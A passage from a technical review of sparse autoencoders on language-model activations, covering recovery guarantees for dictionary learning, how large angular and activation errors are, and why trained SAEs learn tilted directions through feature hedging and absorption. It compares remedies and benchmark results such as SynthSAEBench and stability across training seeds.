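For the two-feature example, this gives 0.26°, which is still 25 times too strict. Both theorems compare two lasso codes, so even if one dictionary is exact, its code includes the lasso's usual shrinkage.

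Jenatton, Gribonval and Bach (2012), in *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning*, compare the lasso's code with the true one. They describe each learned direction by the same formula, cosθ a_i + sinθ u_i, and measure the total error t as the square root of the sum of all the squared angles, in radians. The lasso activates exactly the right latents, with the right signs, if

k(μ + 3t) < 1/2,

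λ is at most 4/9 of the smallest strength, and λ is also large enough to suppress the mismatch error. When there is no noise and strengths can't exceed z_max, the last requirement is

λ > √k z_max t / (2 − 1/(1 − k(μ + 3t))).

In this result, z_max drops out when t is zero, so with exact directions the lasso, unlike thresholding, can handle any ratio between strong and weak features. When the directions are wrong, the ratio matters because strong features produce more mismatch error. With k = 5, μ = 0.05 and t = 0.01 (0.57°), the strongest feature can be up to 6.6 times as strong as the weakest. Under the worst-case condition for thresholding, a ratio of 5 was too large for five active features at any angle.

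Jenatton and colleagues also give a version for strengths with random signs and no upper limit. This version has no factor of √k, but recovery holds with high probability rather than with certainty. In both versions, t combines the errors of all the latents. If 16,384 latents have equal angles, each angle can be at most 1/128 of t.

Two papers by another group use a related method, which minimises total activation subject to a limit on the reconstruction error. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli, 2013) allows a distance δ of at most 1/(20k) between matched directions and requires every active feature to have a strength of exactly 1 or −1. The mismatch error then has a length of at most kδ, and a standard result on sparse recovery limits the error in the code to about nine times that. At δ = 1/(20k) the error in the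 code is at most 9/20, so rounding each value to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1 gives the exact code. The argument doesn't apply to strengths that vary continuously, because rounding can't recover their exact values.

Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2014) allow feature strengths to vary, with an upper limit but no minimum, in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*. Their algorithm sets every activation below 9kδ to zero. They prove that no latent then fires for an absent feature, and that every activation is within 9kδ of the true strength. The algorithm can also zero the activations of weak features, and only features stronger than 18kδ are guaranteed to stay active. With ten active features, 18kδ is 0.3 at an angle of 0.1° and 3.1 at 1°.

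The main condition in the 2014 paper is much stricter, requiring δ to be below 1/(2592k²). This ensures that repeated updates of the codes and the dictionary converge to the true dictionary. A single code can be accurate even when the errors in the directions are larger than this.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, avoid assumptions about random strengths. They start from the reconstruction error. If a dictionary of the right size reconstructs every input to within ε using at most k latents, and the inputs are varied enough, then its directions are within C₁ε of the true ones, after matching and rescaling. The error in each code is at most

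ε(1 + C₁ × total strength) / (L − C₁ε),

where L measures how well separated sets of 2k true directions are. The numerator is the reconstruction error plus the error in the directions multiplied by the total strength of the active features, which is a limit on the mismatch error.

The difficulty is the requirement that the inputs be "varied". Their general count of sufficient inputs is n(k − 1) times the number of possible sets of k features, plus n. This is about 18,000 for 16 features with 3 active, and more than 10¹¹⁰ for 16,384 features with 34 active.

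The next table compares the largest angle each theorem allows with five active features and a coherence of 0.05, assuming its other conditions hold. For Mehta and Gray, λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.05.

| Result | Feature strengths | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholding, worst case | all equal | 3.5° |
| Mehta and Gray, stability | any, if the margin holds | 0.0003° |
| Mehta and Gray, identical supports | lasso activations above τ | 0.04° |
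| Jenatton and colleagues | at least 9/4 of λ | 0.95°, all latents combined |
| Agarwal and colleagues, 2013 | exactly 1 or −1 | 0.6° |
| Agarwal and colleagues, 2014, for learning | limited above, no minimum | 0.0009° |

Thresholding has the largest guaranteed angle in the table, even though it is the crudest method. The angle is large because the strengths are equal and the method is easy to analyse, so it doesn't mean that thresholding gives better codes.

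### Typical errors

A typical case is very different. Suppose 34 features are active at strength 1, all directions in 768 dimensions are random, and each learned direction tilts by 10° in its own random direction. Each active feature adds a vector of length 0.174 to the mismatch error (A − D)z. Because these vectors point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about 0.174 × √34, or 1.02, long. This sum is spread over all 768 dimensions, so its inner product with any one latent's direction is typically 1.02/√768, or 0.037.

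If the solver knows which latents should be active, its error in each of their activations is therefore about 4% of a typical activation. For the other latents, the false signal left after subtracting the correct code has a typical size of 0.037. The largest among 16,384 latents is about √(2 ln 16,384) = 4.4 times that, or 0.16.

| Angle | Typical error per latent | Largest among 16,384 latents |
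|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| 5° | 0.018 | 0.08 |
| 10° | 0.037 | 0.16 |
| 20° | 0.073 | 0.32 |
| 30° | 0.109 | 0.48 |

A feature of strength 0.5 stands out clearly from the largest false signal at 10°, but only barely at 30°. For a tied encoder, the corresponding figures are 0.21 and 0.93 at any angle, because the encoder doesn't subtract the interference that correctly identified features cause.

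These errors grow with √k, so quadrupling the number of active features doubles them. Differences in strength also matter less than in the worst case. If one of the 34 features has strength 10 and the rest have strength 1, the typical error at 10° rises from 0.037 to 0.073. The worst-case inequality treats all 34 features as if they had strength 10.

The estimate is optimistic, since a real solver has to find which features are active. For Herman and Strohmer's simulations with a dictionary error of 10%, the same formula gives a relative error of 2.8% in the code, but they measured 9.7%. They used a lasso, which had to find the active features and also shrank their strengths. Even an error three or four times the estimate would be far smaller than the worst case.

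Failing to meet a guarantee's conditions is therefore weak evidence that a code is wrong. The theorems give sufficient conditions that must hold for every input, including arrangements of features and tilts that may never occur. Most of them also guarantee exact recovery of the support, but a code with a few small spurious activations may be accurate enough for its purpose.

Experiments confirm that codes can be useful well outside the guarantees. In one run by Agarwal and colleagues, with 200 features in 100 dimensions and 3 active at a time, the worst initial direction was about 34° off, while the theorem in their 2014 paper would have required less than 0.003°. The algorithm still reduced the error to about one in a million, which would have been unlikely if its early codes had been useless. FISTA also found fairly accurate codes with the directions from Barin-Pacela and colleagues' 100-feature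 TopK SAE, which were about 22° off. In their dictionary learning experiments, Jenatton and colleagues found that their bounds were too pessimistic and that coherence had a much milder effect than predicted.

The typical estimate can fail too, because it assumes that the latents tilt in unrelated directions. Suppose all 34 active latents tilt by 10° away from the same absent feature, which is perpendicular to the features they represent and has an exact latent. If strengths are non-negative, the errors cannot cancel. When the absent feature's latent is included in the fit, least squares gives it an activation of 34 × tan 10°, or about 6, while the features that are present have strength 1. A shared tilt of 1.7° would be enough to make the absent feature look as strong as the ones present.

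## Why do trained autoencoders learn tilted directions?

Finite data, the random seed and incomplete optimisation cause tilts that differ between training runs. A tilted dictionary can also have a lower training loss than the true one. The tilts that lower the loss point towards or away from particular features, so we can predict which latents will misfire and on which inputs. When many features are active, tilts in unrelated directions mostly cancel, but tilts that several latents share add up.

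### Errors that vary between runs

Retraining an SAE with a new seed gives an idea of the random part of the angular error. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if some latent there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it, so matched latents could still be up to 46° apart. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but most reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. These unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones. They spanned similar subspaces in every run, so part of the variation comes from runs learning different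 directions within a similar subspace.

More data can reduce this variation. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M with 64 active latents. They excluded rarely active latents and those that matched in only one of the other two runs. Of the rest, 15% matched in both other runs after 50 million training tokens, and 76% did after 1 billion. With 256 active latents, however, only 3% of all latents were stable after 1 billion tokens.

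Training can also get stuck. In an example by Tang and colleagues, one latent responds to two perpendicular features while the other never fires. The active latent is 45° from each feature. Small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't reduce the error, although the correct dictionary would have no error.

A latent that is stable across seeds can still be tilted, because systematic errors recur with every seed. Lim and colleagues found, to their surprise, that latents with close neighbours were more stable than isolated ones. They suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts. Shared tilts towards a common feature could also contribute by bringing latents closer together in every run, but the experiment didn't test this.

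### Too few latents in the dictionary

The simplest systematic error occurs when a feature has no latent of its own. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a one-latent SAE on data with two perpendicular features of strength 1. Ideally, the latent would represent only feature 1, but its direction depended on how often the two features occurred together.

| Feature 2 present, with / without feature 1 | Observed tilt | Calculated component of a_2 |
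|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | none | 0 |
| 20% / 0% | towards a_2 | 0.2 |
| 20% / 10% | towards a_2, if the sparsity penalty is low | 0.1 |
| 10% / 20% | away from a_2 | −0.1 |

A short least-squares calculation gives the last column. Suppose the latent has an activation of 1 when feature 1 is present and 0 otherwise. When it is off, the reconstruction consists only of the decoder's bias, so the best bias is the average input without feature 1. The best decoder direction, before scaling to length 1, is the average input with feature 1 minus that bias:

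a_1 + [P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)] a_2,

where P(2 | 1) is the probability that feature 2 is present when feature 1 is. If the features are independent, the bracket is zero and the bias takes up feature 2 instead. In the experiment, the bias did learn a_2, with a length of 0.2. In the second row, the measured component of a_2 was about a quarter as large as that of a_1, in both the encoder and the decoder. The encoder's own tilt probably explains why this is more than 0.2, because it makes the latent fire more strongly when feature 2 is present.

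Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. Mixing in the second feature lowers the average reconstruction error, even though it makes reconstruction worse on some inputs.

A strong sparsity penalty removed the tilt in the third row. A latent tilted towards a_2 also fires when feature 2 appears alone, and that extra activity increases the penalty. The penalty doesn't help in the second row, where feature 2 never appears alone, or in the fourth, where the negative component causes no extra firing.

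Dorrell reaches a similar conclusion for the best possible dictionaries under a lasso penalty. If such a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two features are perpendicular. A latent can exclude the direction of a missing feature if that feature varies widely enough while the latent is off.

To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latents' directions. They subtracted the shift along random directions as a baseline. The remaining shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried. One new latent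 responded to CSS stylesheets. The old latent that lost the largest component of this new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets.

### Too few active latents per input

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still hedge if too few of them can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, f_0, was correlated with the other four, which were otherwise unrelated.

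A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five feature directions. Another SAE started at the true dictionary and was trained with an L0 of 1.8. When f_0 was positively correlated with the other four features, their latents each gained a positive component of f_0, but no components of one another. When the correlation was negative, they gained negative components of f_0. When there was no correlation, the latents didn't mix features.

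In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE limited to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary with the same limit had an error of 4.88. Every latent in the trained SAE was affected. A researcher comparing reconstruction errors at this L0 would reject the correct dictionary.

Their proof explains why training moves away from the true dictionary. It assumes perpendicular features and a tied TopK encoder without biases. Suppose features i and j are both present, but the encoder keeps only latent i. With exact directions, the reconstruction misses feature j entirely, for a squared error of z_j². Now tilt latent i towards a_j, so that its direction is proportional to a_i + εa_j. The error becomes

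(z_j − εz_i)² / (1 + ε²),

which for small ε is lower by about 2εz_i z_j. The tilt adds error on inputs where latent i fires and feature j is either absent or has its own latent active, but this added error grows only as ε².

With strengths of 1 and ε = 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.80 when the encoder drops latent j. It rises from 0 to 0.01 when feature i appears alone, and from 0 to 0.02 when both latents fire. If the last two kinds of input are far more common, a small enough ε still lowers the average error. The true dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum whenever some inputs have more active features than the encoder can keep.

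The tilt that minimizes error can be large. In their two-feature example, the SAE can use only one latent per input. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%. The exact dictionary has an average squared error of 0.4, but tilting latent 1 by 34° reduces it to 0.15.

The proof explains only positive components. Since feature strengths are positive, its formula always favours a tilt towards the missing feature, even if the two features rarely occur together. The evidence for negative components comes from the experiments. The decoder's bias, which the proof leaves out, may account for the difference. As in the one-latent example, the bias can absorb the missing feature's average, so only deviations from that average affect the latent's direction.

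### Too many active latents

When L0 is too high, the loss doesn't push the SAE away from the true dictionary, but other dictionaries may fit equally well. Suppose two perpendicular features always appear one at a time, but the SAE can use two latents at once. If each latent tilts 10° away from the other feature, the two latent directions are 110° apart, and both features lie between them. The SAE can then reconstruct feature 1 with zero error, as it could with exact directions, but it does so with activations of 1.05 and 0.18, the second of which is spurious.

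In the 50-feature model, an SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents were correct. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE recovered the true features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong.

### Looking for the right L0 in Gemma

If two latents for perpendicular features each include a component of 0.2 along the same third feature, the cosine between them is 0.04. Such shared components raise the average absolute cosine between decoder directions. In the toy models, this average was lowest at the correct L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used it as a guide to choosing L0 for language models.

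In BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine was high at low L0 and fell sharply until L0 reached about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best at about that L0. Most of the public SAEs surveyed had an L0 below 100, which suggests that tilts from excessive sparsity are common.

The evidence that 200 is the correct L0 is weaker, because nobody knows the true L0 of Gemma's activations. In one layer, the average cosine was nearly flat over a wide range above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the average cosine mainly to rule out clearly wrong values. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, so a single L0 may be too low for some latents and too high for others.

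### Absorption when one feature implies another

Feature absorption can occur even when every feature has a latent. As in the earlier "dog" example, the specific latent's direction includes some of the general feature's direction, and the general latent fires less or not at all.

*A is for Absorption* gives activations from trained toy SAEs. In one experiment, the specific feature always had strength 1 when present, while the general feature's strength varied.

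| General feature | Specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The specific latent needs an activation of 1.27 to supply its feature at a strength of 1, so its direction must have a cosine of about 0.79 with that feature, a tilt of 38° towards the general feature. It therefore also supplies 0.78 of the general feature, and the general latent adds only what is missing. Someone who reads the general latent's activation would conclude that the general feature is weak or absent.

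In a language model, a much smaller tilt can have the same effect. One Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that fires for most words starting with S but not for "short". Another latent fires for "short". Its cosine with the "starts with S" direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When researchers removed this component from the "short" latent, ablating that latent no longer significantly affected the model's spelling.

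Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and at lower L0, so widening an SAE can increase absorption even though it reduces hedging. A very low L0 can make both worse.

A penalty on the number of active latents can also favour merging related features. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares using one latent for a whole family of features with using a separate latent for each of k active members. The shared latent uses k − 1 fewer active latents but leaves a squared error of α²k, where α is the size of each member's distinct part. Sharing therefore gives a lower total loss when the penalty per active latent exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With two active members and α = 0.2, this threshold is 0.08. Zhang and colleagues also call this outcome absorption, but here the specific latents disappear instead of the general one staying off.

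### A component of 0.2, worked through

Suppose feature 2 is present on 30% of inputs with feature 1 and 10% of inputs without it, and only feature 1 has a latent. The hedging formula gives the latent a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 along a_2. After scaling to length 1, the latent's direction is 0.98 a_1 + 0.20 a_2, a tilt of 11°. If the encoder has the same tilt, as in the hedging experiments, the latent's activation is 0.20 when feature 2 appears alone at strength 1.

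The next table compares this latent with two others, one with a negative component and one with a tilted decoder but an exact encoder. The calculations leave out biases and use plain ReLU.

| Active features | Both tilted towards a_2 | Both tilted away from a_2 | Only decoder tilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

If feature 1 is present on 25% of inputs, feature 2 appears alone on 7.5%, so about 23% of the activations in the first column are spurious. These spurious activations are all weak.

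The last column resembles the specific latent in absorption, which *A is for Absorption* tests in another toy SAE. There, the specific feature appeared with the general one 95% of the time. The specific latent's activation of 1.05 when both were present implies a tilt of about 18° towards the general feature. Yet the specific latent stayed at zero when the general feature appeared alone. The general latent activated at only 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. So a component of 0.2 in the decoder implies weak false activations only if the encoder has a similar component.

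### What the remedies cost

Setting L0 correctly removed the mixing in toy models where every feature had a latent. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 fell to about 7.6, but the latents still contained parts of the missing features. Finding the right L0 requires training several SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training. This worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

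Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by dividing the latents into nested groups and training each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest group must do this without the specific latents outside it, so a general latent in that group has to fire whenever its feature is present. In the toy model in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, this prevented the absorption found in a standard SAE.

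But the small groups are narrow SAEs, so they are also prone to hedging. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, Chanin and colleagues found that hedging added positive components of the specific features to the general latent's encoder, while absorption added negative ones. Giving the inner group's loss a weight of 0.25 made the two nearly cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one led to better scores on several benchmarks than standard SAEs or ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. However, one set of weights can't always balance the two errors for every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the extra reconstructions take more computation and don't guarantee the same features in every run.

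Orthogonality penalties push decoder directions apart. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the sum of squared inner products between all pairs of decoder directions to the loss, multiplied by a chosen weight. The penalty discourages several latents from sharing a component of the same feature. It doesn't directly affect a tilt towards a feature that has no latent, and it can create tilts when the true feature directions aren't perpendicular. If two features are 60° apart, for example, making their latents perpendicular requires tilts that add up to at least 30°.

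Latents can also be perpendicular to each other and still all point in the wrong directions. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes a model with four features, one in each direction along the two axes of a plane. Each input combined one feature from each axis, and the SAEs mostly learned the four diagonals, 45° from the true features. The diagonals have the same angles between them as the true directions, so a penalty on cosines can't favour the correct set. Penalising absolute cosines didn't help, and sometimes made latents collapse onto the same direction.

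Jin and colleagues argue that a uniform orthogonality penalty can also destroy latents for rare features. They improved results further by combining an orthogonality penalty with their own penalty, described earlier.

Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which constrains some learned directions to match known ones. It improved recovery in their experiments, but it requires a reliable estimate of those directions before training.

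## How large are the activation errors in trained autoencoders?

Training can favour tilted directions, but the size of a tilt doesn't determine the size of the activation error. A separate encoder may compensate for the tilt, and interference causes errors even when every direction is exact. To separate these effects, we need to know the true features and their strengths, and we know these only for artificial data.

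### Detecting features in a large artificial dataset

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed *SynthSAEBench* to resemble language-model activations. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at once, and their typical strengths are 4 to 5. About two thirds of the features belong to a hierarchy, in which a feature can be active only when its more general parent is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

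Their SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because language models probably have more features than any SAE has latents. They treat each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction is closest to its own. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that occur when that feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

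The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. If precision and recall are equal, a typical latent misses about one in eight of its feature's occurrences, and about one in eight of its activations is spurious. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision, the same trade-off as changing the threshold in a tied encoder.

Logistic regression classifiers trained on the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974. Each classifier uses one fixed direction and a threshold, as a latent in a one-pass encoder does, so the limits of one-pass encoders can't explain most of the SAEs' errors. But the comparison somewhat favours the classifiers. They covered only the 4,096 most frequent features, and each had a threshold tuned to maximise F1, whereas a latent counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero.

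Exact directions wouldn't remove all of the error either. The activations have an average length of 28, so their component along an unrelated direction is typically about 28/√768, or 1. If this interference is normally distributed and a feature always has strength 4.5 when present, a tied encoder with the exact direction and the best threshold has an F1 of about 0.92 for a feature present on 1% of inputs. The F1 is about 0.86 for a feature present on 0.2% of inputs, the average rate in this dataset.

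Random tilts lower the first figure to 0.91 at 10°, 0.89 at 20° and 0.78 at 37°. An F1 of 0.88 is therefore compatible with a wide range of angles, including zero.

Direction scores suggest that the angles between features and the latents of trained SAEs are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the same benchmark. The best average cosine between a feature and its closest latent was 0.83, for a TopK SAE with 100 active latents. That corresponds to 34° if every feature is equally far from its closest latent, but some features may have no suitable latent.

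Training settings also matter a lot. The TopK score was only 0.64 with 20 active latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which had the best direction scores and the best F1 in the original experiments, scored 0.31 with 20 active latents and 0.38 with 100.

### Better directions, worse detection

Direction scores can improve while F1 falls. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this when they increased the standard deviation of feature strengths from 0.5 to 10 and kept the SAEs' L0 at 25.

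Strong activations help training find the right direction. The reconstruction error from a tilt grows with the feature's strength, and the training loss squares that error. At the same tilt, one input with strength 15 adds as much to the loss as nine inputs with strength 5.

Detection also depends on the weak activations, which become harder to separate from interference. If we ignore the hierarchy, a standard deviation of 10 roughly doubles the typical interference, to about 2, and about 40% of a feature's occurrences have a strength below 2. Many of these have zero strength, because the data generator replaces negative strengths with zero. The paper's definition of F1 appears to count these zero-strength cases as occurrences. If so, no detector could find them, and part of the fall in F1 is an artefact of the scoring.

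Matching pursuit SAEs also do better on one score and worse on others. Instead of using a trained encoder, they choose latents one at a time by plain matching pursuit, both during and after training. On *SynthSAEBench*, they explained more variance than any other design but had poor direction scores and F1.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the overlap between features by changing the number of dimensions, from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, explained variance fell for the other SAEs but rose for matching pursuit SAEs, even as the matching pursuit SAEs' direction scores and F1 fell. The researchers conclude that matching pursuit SAEs exploit chance overlaps between features.

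At each step, matching pursuit picks the latent that best fits what remains of the activation. By a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random directions removes about 5% of the remaining squared length in 256 dimensions, but only about 1% in 1,536. When overlap is high, a few wrong latents can therefore reconstruct a good part of an activation, and the loss only weakly penalizes them.

### Separating encoder errors from dictionary errors

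In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured directions and activations in the same trained SAEs. They generated data from between 3,072 and 12,288 random features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. They then held each trained decoder fixed and compared the codes inferred by the SAE's own encoder and by FISTA. The last two columns give the correlation between the inferred and true activation strengths.

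| SAE | True features | Average cosine (angle) | Encoder | FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 (11°) | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 (11°) | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 (14°) | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 (36°) | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 (39°) | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 (68°) | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 (77°) | 0.048 | 0.048 |

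When the angular error is 11°, the encoder causes most of the activation error. For the ReLU SAE in the first row, the inferred strengths capture 69% of the variation in true strengths (measured by squared correlation) with the encoder and 95% with FISTA. The tilts can therefore account for a loss of at most about 5% of the variation when FISTA is used, and its sparsity penalty may cause some of that loss.

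These results agree with the earlier estimate of typical errors. With 60 active features of strength 1 and tilts of 11° in unrelated directions, the estimated error is about 0.05 per latent. The correlation would be about 0.94 if every latent had this error, and above 0.99 if only the correct latents did. The measured correlations, 0.975 and 0.947, lie between these values.

A better solver helps less in the lower rows because the dictionary is poor, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found. Choi and colleagues therefore trained dictionaries with FISTA instead of an encoder. Their method refits the strengths to undo the lasso's shrinkage and penalises similar directions that are active together. It recovered directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including those where ordinary SAEs failed. So solving for the code during training doesn't always cause the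 overfitting seen with matching pursuit. But the test was easier in one respect, because the data had no hierarchy and features occurred independently.

### Good scores with bad directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a harder artificial problem, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active at a time. Typical interference is √(20/100), or about 0.45, times a typical feature's strength. Even with exact directions, a tied encoder with its threshold at half that strength would wrongly activate roughly 400 features per input.

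Only TopK recovered the features when all were equally common. With a BatchTopK SAE, 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. When feature frequencies varied widely, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. If recovery here also means a cosine above 0.8, the latent for a recovered feature could still be almost 37° away from it.

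The SAEs recovered mainly the most frequent features, so the share of features they missed overstates how often the activations are wrong. In this dataset, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of feature occurrences, and the most frequent 43% account for about 99%. An SAE that recovers 9% of the features may have a suitable latent for more than half of the features present on a typical input, but it has none for most of the rare features.

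Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether one could detect bad directions with the usual scores for language-model SAEs. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, holding parts of each SAE at or near random values. In one version, each decoder direction started out random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.80 with that initial direction. They also tried stricter limits with BatchTopK SAEs.

| Minimum cosine with start | Largest angle from start | Explained variance | Concept detection, one latent | Causal editing |
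|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

The score barely fell on the editing test, which changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, and checks that other facts stay the same. The drop in the concept detection score is larger than it looks in the table, because guessing scores 0.5. Under the strictest limit, the best single latent kept about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

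The limits also give a lower bound on the angular error. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given feature. A latent that starts in a random direction and moves at most 18° therefore ends at least about 72° from the feature, or about 66° if it starts from the closest of the 73,728 starting directions. With a limit of 37°, these bounds are 53° and 47°.

Latents with such large decoder errors could still detect concepts because their encoders trained freely, so good concept detection is not evidence of small angles. The baselines also do not show that fully trained SAEs have large angles. Across three layers from two language models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at concept detection in 21 of the comparisons and at editing in 20.

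### Agreement between runs on language models

For a language model, researchers can compare SAEs only with one another or with indirect evidence such as text descriptions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M, using different seeds. They matched latents between the SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same counterpart both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. When the researchers compared one SAE with eight others, about 35% of its latents had no counterpart in any of them. The cosines fell into a high group and a low group, so few latents had a cosine near the average.

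Song and colleagues found that agreement depends strongly on how often a latent fires. The table covers a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M. The last column converts each cosine into a per-run angular error, assuming that the two runs' errors are equally large and unrelated.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine between runs | Implied error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 44° |
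| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 31° |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 24° |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 20° |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.964 | 11° |

These angles are rough estimates. The cosines in the middle row have a standard deviation of 0.21, so many latents must agree much better than the average and some much worse. The conversion also misses any tilt that both runs share, so it can understate the error.

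Comparing runs can also overstate the error. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The learned directions had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but only 0.77 with the directions from another run. Each feature had several good candidate latents, and different runs ended up with different ones.

The least stable latents also contribute little to a model's output. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues classified 52% of TopK latents as stable and 10% as unstable. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the unstable latents' lower frequency. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

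An SAE can be stable but inaccurate. Gerasimov and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation were far more stable than TopK SAEs, with about 81% of latents stable and fewer than 1% unstable. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these SAEs did poorly at both learning feature directions and detecting features on a version of *SynthSAEBench* with a deeper hierarchy. The datasets differ, but the results are what we would expect if a training objective tilts the learned directions the same way in every run.

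### When matched latents activate differently

Comparing directions also doesn't show whether matched latents activate on the same inputs. Nelson and colleagues, for example, found that two TopK encoders on Pythia-160M shared only about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical input.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, derives a formula that combines both kinds of disagreement. Suppose a latent adds f d to an activation and its match in another run adds f′ d′. Li squares the distance between these two contributions, sums it over all inputs, and divides by the summed squares of the first contribution. The result is

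1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. Two latents contribute nearly the same thing only if all three numbers are close to 1.

If the activations are identical, the error is 2 − 2c. Song and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.80, which gives an error of 0.40, so the difference between the contributions is 63% as large as the first contribution. The error is also 0.40 if the directions are identical but the activations have a cosine of 0.80. If both cosines are 0.80, the error is 0.72.

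Li tested the consequences on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, by removing one latent's contribution, separately removing its match's contribution, and comparing the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the SAE's width.

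In a control, Li kept every decoder direction but moved the encoder directions and their biases to different latents. Every pair still had a decoder cosine of 1, but none passed the test. Ordinary pairs generally passed when their decoder directions were within about 16° of each other and their encoder directions within about 45°, and failed otherwise. Most of the pairs that researchers count as shared at a cosine of 0.7 could therefore fail this test, although Li's thresholds come from vision models and may differ for language models.

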